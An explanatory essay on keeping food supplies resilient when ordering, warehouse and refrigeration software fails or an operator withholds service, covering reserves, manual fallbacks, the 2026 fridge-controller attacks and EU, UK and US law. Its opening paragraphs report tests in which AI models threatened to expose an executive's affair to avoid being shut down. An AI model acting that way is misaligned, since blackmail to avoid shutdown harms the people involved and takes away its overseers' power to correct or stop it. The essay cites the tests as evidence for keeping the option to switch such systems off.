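The closest published case to a threat comes from tests that Anthropic reported in June 2025. The company gave models from several developers access to a fictional firm's email, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs of one version of the test. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the figure does not predict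 how often this would happen in ordinary use.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that a model can make a threat without anyone telling it to, but weak evidence that one could withhold food supplies. The fictional executive did not depend on the model for anything, the threat required only an embarrassing secret, and the researchers could end each test at any time without disrupting anyone's food supply. To withhold food, a system would have to keep thousands of shops short for days while their staff, suppliers and competitors tried to work around it, all while retaining its own access to power and computers.

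The tests matter more for the decision to stop a system. Evidence that a model sometimes deceives people raises the estimated probability that it will cause harm, which strengthens the case for switching it off when something looks wrong. A firm can switch off a deceptive email assistant with little disruption, but a supermarket chain that found similar behaviour in its only ordering system would have to decide whether it could fill its shops the next morning without it.

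## Ways to keep a workable alternative, and what they cost

A supermarket chain with a second way to fill its shelves can switch off an ordering system it no longer trusts, or turn down an operator that demands more money. Emerson described four balancing operations that cover most ways of keeping such an alternative. People can need the supplier's goods less, find other sources, make the supplier need them more, or leave the supplier with nobody else to deal with.

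A measure improves bargaining power against an operator only if it still works when the operator's software is off. Ten days of food in a warehouse don't help a city hold out longer if only the operator's database shows where each pallet is and which shop needs it.

### Simpler food

People can do little to reduce their need for food beyond eating less for a while or eating simpler food. Rationing requires some way to stop people from buying their ration twice. Paper coupons still work when software fails, but a limit that shops enforce through a loyalty app may not.

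A simpler range of food is also much easier to distribute by hand. Suppose a distribution centre supplies 100 shops with 20,000 products. Planners would have to set two million quantities, one for each product in each shop, which they couldn't do overnight. If the centre sends every shop the same mixture of 50 staples, staff only have to choose the size of each shop's load, which takes 100 numbers. Albert Heijn's centres, which sent some shops mostly bananas, might have done better with a standard load planned in advance.

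Defra's pandemic food boxes had standard contents for everyone. A fallback plan based on such boxes takes little work to write, but shoppers would lose most of their choice, and people who need infant formula or gluten-free food would need separate deliveries.

### What reserves cost

Stocks are the most common way to have another source of food, and countries differ enormously in how much they keep:

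| Country | Food reserve |
|---|---|
| Finland | Nine months of grain, up from six before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 |
| Switzerland | About three months of food, with plans for a year |
| Sweden | Rebuilding, with the aim of 3,000 kilocalories a day per person for a year |
| Norway | Rebuilding, with a plan for 82,500 tonnes of grain over five years |
| Britain | No national reserve; depends on stocks in homes and businesses |

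The Finnish, Swedish and Norwegian figures come from GZERO Media's *For Europe, food security becomes national security*, which describes Norway's planned reserve as enough for three months. The reserve would hold about 15 kilograms of grain per person, enough to meet a person's energy needs for about 25 days. It would last three months only if Norwegians got most of their calories from other food.

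Sweden's aim is far more ambitious. Feeding 10.6 million people entirely on grain at that rate would take about 3.4 million tonnes. At an assumed €200 a tonne, the grain would cost €680 million, or about €64 per person. If storage, interest and losses came to a tenth of the grain's value each year, keeping the reserve would cost about €6 per person a year.

Finland finances its emergency supplies through a small levy on energy. Switzerland makes importers of essential goods hold stocks and lets them recover the cost through a charge on those goods, which consumers pay in higher prices. Official estimates have put the Swiss cost at roughly 10 to 15 francs per person a year, including fuel and medicines.

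The Swiss companies sell their oldest stock and replace it, so little of it spoils, but the reserve may sit in the same buildings as ordinary stock and depend on the same software. Switzerland has used its reserves in shortages, for example by releasing fuel when low water on the Rhine held up barges in 2018. The companies holding the fuel could still find and ship it, so the release tested whether stocks could make up for lost transport, but not whether companies could release them during a software failure. Grain in a separate silo is safer from such a failure, though the mills and bakeries that use it may still be vulnerable.

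The European Commission's *EU stockpiling strategy* (2025) leaves each member state responsible for its own supplies. It sets up a purely advisory network of national officials that can list essential goods and recommend minimum stocks. According to PreventionWeb's *EU stockpiling strategy*, the plan definitely covers medical supplies and energy equipment, but food is only a potential part of it.

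The strategy also considers "virtual stockpiles", in which companies agree to supply goods in a crisis. These save the cost of a separate warehouse and avoid waste, but a company cannot keep its promise if it cannot run its own warehouse. Governments would have to check each company's plan for finding and shipping the goods by hand.

Progress has been slow. A working party of member states still had the strategy on its agenda in February 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026). A separate proposal would add rules on food supply in emergencies to the EU's farm-market regulation. Work on it began in July 2025 and has reached the European Parliament, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Unia Europejska zmienia zasady bezpieczeństwa żywności. Polska z nowym obowiązkiem*. In November the EU recommended that every household keep 72 hours of basic supplies.

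Officials may have been slow to plan for software failures because they worried more about wars and harvests. In September 2026, a few weeks before the attacks on supermarkets, the European Commission surveyed its expert group on food crises. Members rated geopolitical risks at 4.2 out of 5 and technology risks at 2.9, according to the Commission's *State of Food Security in the EU* (2026). The survey received 29 replies, so it is only a rough guide to official opinion.

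### An extra week of food at home

Food in a kitchen cupboard passes the software test better than any other reserve, because the household can eat it without anyone's permission. Defra's pandemic food boxes each held about a week of basic food for one person and cost about £43, including delivery. At that price, an extra week of food for an average British household of 2.4 people would cost about £103.

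British food prices have risen by more than a third since 2020, but a household buying its own rice, pasta, beans and tinned fish would pay much less than the government did for delivered boxes. About £100 is therefore probably still an upper estimate of the household's cost.

A household that eats its oldest tins first and replaces them spends most of this money only once. If it throws away a tenth of the food each year and could have earned 5 percent on the money, the supply costs about £15 a year, or 30 pence a week.

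The extra week of stock would let the invented city last 17.5 days longer. With 30 percent of normal supply still arriving and rations set at 70 percent of normal consumption, five days of stock would last 12.5 days, and 12 days of stock would last 30. An operator that threatened to stop deliveries would then have to keep its own business closed for a month before the city ran out.

Some households don't have the £100. Buying the food for all of Britain's roughly 28 million households would cost £2.9 billion. Giving it only to the 34 percent who did not report having three days of food that needs no cooking would cost about £1 billion, and would do more to protect the households that would go hungry first. Storage space is also a problem, especially for families living in a single room.

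Governments also have to choose when to ask people to stock up. Britain's "Be Ready" campaign, which GZERO Media reports began in October 2026, set off a nationwide surge in sales of bottled water and tinned food. Such a surge does little harm while warehouses are working, because shops can restock, but the same purchases during a stoppage would be panic buying. American officials have taken the opposite position. Vice President JD Vance told Fox News that people had no need to stock up.

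### A second system that shares nothing with the first

A fallback can save a city money even if the city never uses it. In the bargaining example, a fallback worth 60 cut the operator's price from 60 to 30. The city therefore gains from keeping the fallback if upkeep costs less than 30 a month.

A second supplier provides this protection only if it does not depend on the same equipment or software as the first. Britain avoided the attacks on Danfoss refrigeration equipment in France because most British shops use controllers from another company, RDM. But this left much of the country dependent on a single maker, a risk that is easy to misjudge. In late October 2026 a researcher at the consultancy Omega Solutions found a serious flaw in RDM's controllers too. RDM told the BBC that comparisons with the French attack were unfair because an intruder would first have needed to obtain a piece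 of hardware, according to Cybernews' *Covert operation saves tens of thousands of UK fridges from rogue hackers*.

Retailers, researchers and officials then spent about three weeks fixing the vulnerability in secret, according to *UK finds fix for fridge and freezer vulnerability after European hacks* (2026). They took thousands of controllers, which ran tens of thousands of fridges and freezers, off the open internet. Staff at some sites unplugged network cables and watched the temperatures themselves. One large chain disconnected hundreds of devices a day for a week, according to Enikos.gr's *Βρετανία*, which draws on the BBC's investigation.

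This is a good example of a fallback that works with the software off. The compressors kept running, and staff needed only a thermometer and someone to call if the temperature rose. The fallback took the retailers many evenings and weekends of work. Cybernews reports that smaller cold-storage firms, which have fewer technicians, may still be exposed.

On 5 November five American agencies advised businesses to take refrigeration controllers off the public internet, change default passwords, replace equipment that no longer gets updates and keep tested backups offline. They also recommended limits on the temperatures a device will accept, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). A limit built into the freezer can protect the food even after an intruder takes over the controller.

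The agencies warned that intruders can also hide the true temperature from staff, so a shop needs an alarm that does not get its reading from the controller. Ireland's cybersecurity centre advised businesses to check all remotely accessible refrigeration, whoever made it, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*.

Many owners acted, and by 5 November the number of exposed controllers of the types intruders had attacked had fallen 53 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks*. Nearly half were still exposed more than three weeks after the French attack, even though disconnecting them is cheap.

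Replacing an old controller is harder to justify. Suppose a new one costs €10,000 and lasts ten years. If an attack costs the shop €43,000, roughly the average implied by the French foreign ministry's estimate, replacement saves money only if the yearly chance of an attack is above 2.3 percent. Some French shops lost more than €130,000, according to LBC's *British supermarkets on high alert as freezers across Europe hit*. A loss that large would lower the threshold to below 0.8 percent.

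Ordering and warehouse software needs a different fallback, because staff cannot measure future sales by hand the way they can read a thermometer. IO+'s *Cyberattacks on food logistics* (2026), published while Albert Heijn's warehouses were largely stopped, argues that companies need a simpler, more analogue way of working during such stoppages. At a minimum, a warehouse could save a list of every product's location each night on a computer it controls, along with a standard load for each shop. The list costs almost nothing, but it helps only in warehouses where people can reach the shelves.

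### Rights to repair and to switch

Some laws make it easier to leave a supplier. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a customer can move its data and services from one cloud company to another with at most two months' notice and, normally, a transition of up to 30 days. This should reduce the price a cloud company can charge at renewal. Switching this way is too slow to help in a sudden stoppage, and a right to copy data is of little use once the database stops responding, so the customer has to make the copy beforehand.

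Companies can also place a copy of the supplier's program with a third party, which releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or breaks the contract. This arrangement, called software escrow, works only if the customer has people who can install and run the program, and the customer can't be sure the copy works until someone has tried it.

Repair rules can still leave farmers dependent on the manufacturer. John Deere's settlement with the FTC should give farmers the tools that dealers have, and Colorado has required manufacturers to provide tools and manuals for farm equipment since 2024. The EU's right-to-repair directive mainly covers household goods, so it does less for farm equipment such as milking robots. If a repair tool has to contact the manufacturer's server before it will restart a machine, the manufacturer can still block the restart. A rule meant to protect farmers' bargaining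 power would therefore require tools that work offline.

### Giving the operator more to lose

A government can make an operator need the public more by giving it something valuable, such as a licence or a large public contract, that it would lose after a deliberate stoppage. The invented city could also ask for a bond, which is money that the operator deposits with a third party and loses if it cuts off supply. A bond of 40 would lower the price from 60 to 40 in a one-month bargain. At 5 percent interest, the bond would cost the operator only 2 a year.

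When a single company feeds a city, the government can credibly threaten to cancel its licence only if someone else can run the system. Otherwise, cancelling the licence would cut off the city's food. In Britain, a court can appoint an administrator to keep a water or energy company's supply running, but this arrangement does not cover supermarkets.

A bond or fine would not deter an intruder, who loses nothing when the company pays. Penalizing every stoppage could also do harm. Ahold Delhaize switched off its own systems to contain an intruder, and a company facing a large penalty might wait too long to do the same. A sensible contract would penalize a refusal to restore supply but exempt precautionary shutdowns.

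Some food companies in the EU already risk large fines if they neglect cybersecurity. The NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large businesses in food wholesaling and industrial food production. They must manage cybersecurity risks, including those from their suppliers, and plan for backups and crises. They must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally submit a final report a month later. Member states must set the maximum fine for breaking these rules to at least €7 million or 1.4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Ahold Delhaize, 1.4 percent would be more than €1 billion, over ten times the profit it expected to lose from its stoppage.

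The NIS2 directive has two gaps that matter for bargaining power. It requires business continuity plans but sets no minimum amount of food that a company must be able to move without its software. It also does not clearly cover businesses that only run shops, and many small shops are below its size limit. The November attacks hit such shops. According to TechCentral.ie, all 23 affected shops of the Swedish chain ICA had connected their refrigeration outside the chain's central network, and independent owners ran the five affected Spar shops in Belgium. The Commission proposed targeted changes to NIS2 in January 2026, according to EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026). After the November attacks, it also planned to examine supermarket chains' emergency plans, according to UA.News' *European Commission convenes meetings over refrigeration cyberattacks*.

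Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report serious incidents and flaws that attackers are using (CERT-SE, *EU varnar för cyberincidenter i kyl- och fryssystem*, 2026). It does not require them to fix the controllers in the French shops. Martin (2026), in *EU cyber law won’t force fixes for fridge controllers*, reports that the duty to fix flaws excludes products put on the market before 11 December 2027 and ends with the support period that the manufacturer chooses.

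In October 2025 Danfoss ended all service for several old products because further support would have created new legal duties to provide security updates. It already knew the risk, since intruders had attacked Russian supermarkets and 40 shops in Israel through its controllers. From December 2027 the law will require manufacturers to set support periods that reflect how long people can expect to use a product, which should help with the next generation of equipment.

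New EU liability rules, which also start in December 2026, will let courts treat a product as defective if its maker fails to provide security updates. Only individuals can claim under these rules, and damage to property used purely for business isn't covered, so a supermarket would have to rely on its contract or national law to recover the cost of spoiled meat.

Britain and the United States impose fewer binding duties on the food sector. Britain's network security regulations of 2018 cover energy, transport, health and drinking water, but not food. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend them to data centres and outside IT providers. It could therefore apply to a grocer's software supplier more easily than to the grocer. A British law on connected devices sets minimum security standards only for certain consumer products, according to 1news.az's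 *Cyber-attack on supermarket freezers raises alarm over connected devices*.

A 2022 US law directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to make rules requiring important companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The US advice on refrigeration is voluntary.

### Acting together and taking control

The public can also limit the operator's other buyers. Suppose the operator could make a profit of 30 a month by selling the invented city's food elsewhere if talks failed. If the city had no fallback, it would pay 75 instead of 60. If all the places that might buy the food bargained together, the operator would lose this alternative and the price would return to 60.

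Grocers could bargain jointly with a software company, much as American law has let farmers sell jointly since 1922. Joint bargaining costs little, but competition authorities worry that buyers who bargain together will also fix the prices they charge customers. It can also leave every member with the same supplier, which gets them a better contract but means that one failure could disrupt them all. A group could avoid relying on a single supplier by negotiating common terms with two.

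Competition law can stop an operator from becoming the only choice. In December 2024 an American court blocked a merger between two large grocery chains, Kroger and Albertsons. Authorities reviewing a merger usually compare companies that sell the same thing to the same customers. To prevent rivals from all stopping at once, they would also have to check which ones use the same ordering software, cloud company and refrigeration equipment.

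Governments can also order companies to supply food. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill certain orders first. President Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat plants open after COVID-19 outbreaks had closed some of them. Many reopened, but slaughter stayed below normal for weeks because workers were still sick. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers requisition property in an emergency, under regulations that lapse after 30 days. The government did not use the act during the pandemic.

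Requisition has the same weakness with machines as with sick workers, because officials can quickly take over a warehouse and still be unable to find the food in it. To make the power useful, a government would have to require large operators to keep their passwords, stock lists and manuals where officials could get them in an emergency. It would also need people who had practised running such a warehouse. Storing every operator's passwords in one place would create an obvious target, so each operator could instead keep its own sealed copy offline.

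### What an exercise should measure

Companies' claims about their fallbacks are weak evidence until someone has tested them by switching the software off and counting what still arrives. The food sector has fewer compulsory tests than banking. EU stress tests of food supply are voluntary, and the Commission's researchers began developing methods for them only in 2025–26, according to Dnews' *Χωρίς σχέδιο για την επάρκεια τροφίμων και νερού η Ευρώπη*, which summarises an opinion piece calling for binding rules.

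CISA's *Critical Questions and Considerations for Cold Chain Storage and Dry Ice Operations* gets closer to a useful test. It prompts cold stores to establish how long they could keep goods at a safe temperature if an intruder locked them out of their systems, and when they last tested this. A distribution centre could measure the equivalent for food with its ordering and warehouse software off:

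- deliveries that reach the right shops, as a share of a normal day, with chilled food and staples counted separately
- how many days staff can keep this up
- how many people it takes, what their usual jobs are and who does those jobs in the meantime

The number of days matters because staff improve with practice and then get tired or have to return to other work. Suppose an exercise delivers 10 percent of normal on the first day, 30 percent on the next two and 50 percent on the following four. The invented city has five days of stock and rations food to 70 percent:

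| What planners assume after the exercise | How long the city's food lasts |
|---|---|
| They test one day and assume 10 percent throughout | 8 days |
| They test a week, and staff then sustain 60 percent | 35 days |
| They test a week, but borrowed office staff then leave and deliveries fall to 40 percent | 16 days |

A one-day test would have made the city look much weaker than it was, while a one-week test could make it look twice as strong as it was if nobody asked where the extra workers came from. An announced exercise can also mislead, because managers may fill the shelves and call in their most experienced people beforehand.

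A large chain can afford to test manual operation. Each of Albert Heijn's seven distribution centres supplies an average of about €7 million of shop sales a day. If staff working by hand delivered only half of that and customers bought the rest elsewhere, the chain would lose about €1.5 million in profit per day of testing, at 40 cents per euro of lost sales. Starting with bread alone would cost far less.

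### When a safeguard makes things worse

Every alternative costs money, even when nothing goes wrong. The Commission warns in its strategy that stockpiling is expensive, can unbalance markets and may end in waste. These problems are worst for perishable food such as chilled chicken, which would spoil before an emergency came. In *EU Medical Countermeasures and Stockpiling Strategies*, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, says it wants public money to cover storage and refrigeration costs. Taxpayers would then pay these costs instead of shoppers, but the costs would be no lower.

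Some measures cost little. At a chain with Albert Heijn's sales of about €21 billion a year, spending €8 million a year on a manual fallback would take about 4 cents of every €100 in sales. A second set of warehouses would cost far more, and the higher prices would hit poorer households hardest. Preparing to move 50 staples by hand is therefore a better use of money than duplicating the whole system.

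Forcing manufacturers to open up their equipment could help attackers as well as repairers. A tool that lets any workshop restart a tractor may also help a thief, and Newag argues that outsiders who alter train software could endanger passengers. But keeping equipment's workings secret has not protected food shops well. LBC's *UK meat processing firms hit amid fridge and freezer cyber attacks* reports that the French attack involved old equipment connected to the internet with default passwords.

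Outsiders also find flaws that manufacturers miss. Bowman (2025) reports that testers hired by the refrigeration company Copeland found ten in its controllers. Deciding when to publish flaws is harder. Security researchers told Danfoss about serious flaws in 2025 and waited until August 2026 to publish them, two months before the French attack. It is not known whether the attackers learned anything from the report. In Britain, the researchers kept the details secret while retailers secured their equipment, which seems safer. Neither case is a reason to deny owners the tools to repair a machine in person, since those tools need not work over the internet.

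Automation can also make the food supply more reliable, so a safeguard that removes it may do harm. A connected freezer, for example, can warn a technician at night that its compressor is failing. Suppose a shop would lose its stock to an undetected breakdown once in 20 years without these warnings, and to a hacker once in 100 years with the freezer online. If the shop takes the freezer offline and nobody checks the temperature at night, it avoids the hacking risk but takes on one five times as large. Keeping the freezer offline and adding a separate alarm that can send warnings but not receive commands would protect the shop against both.
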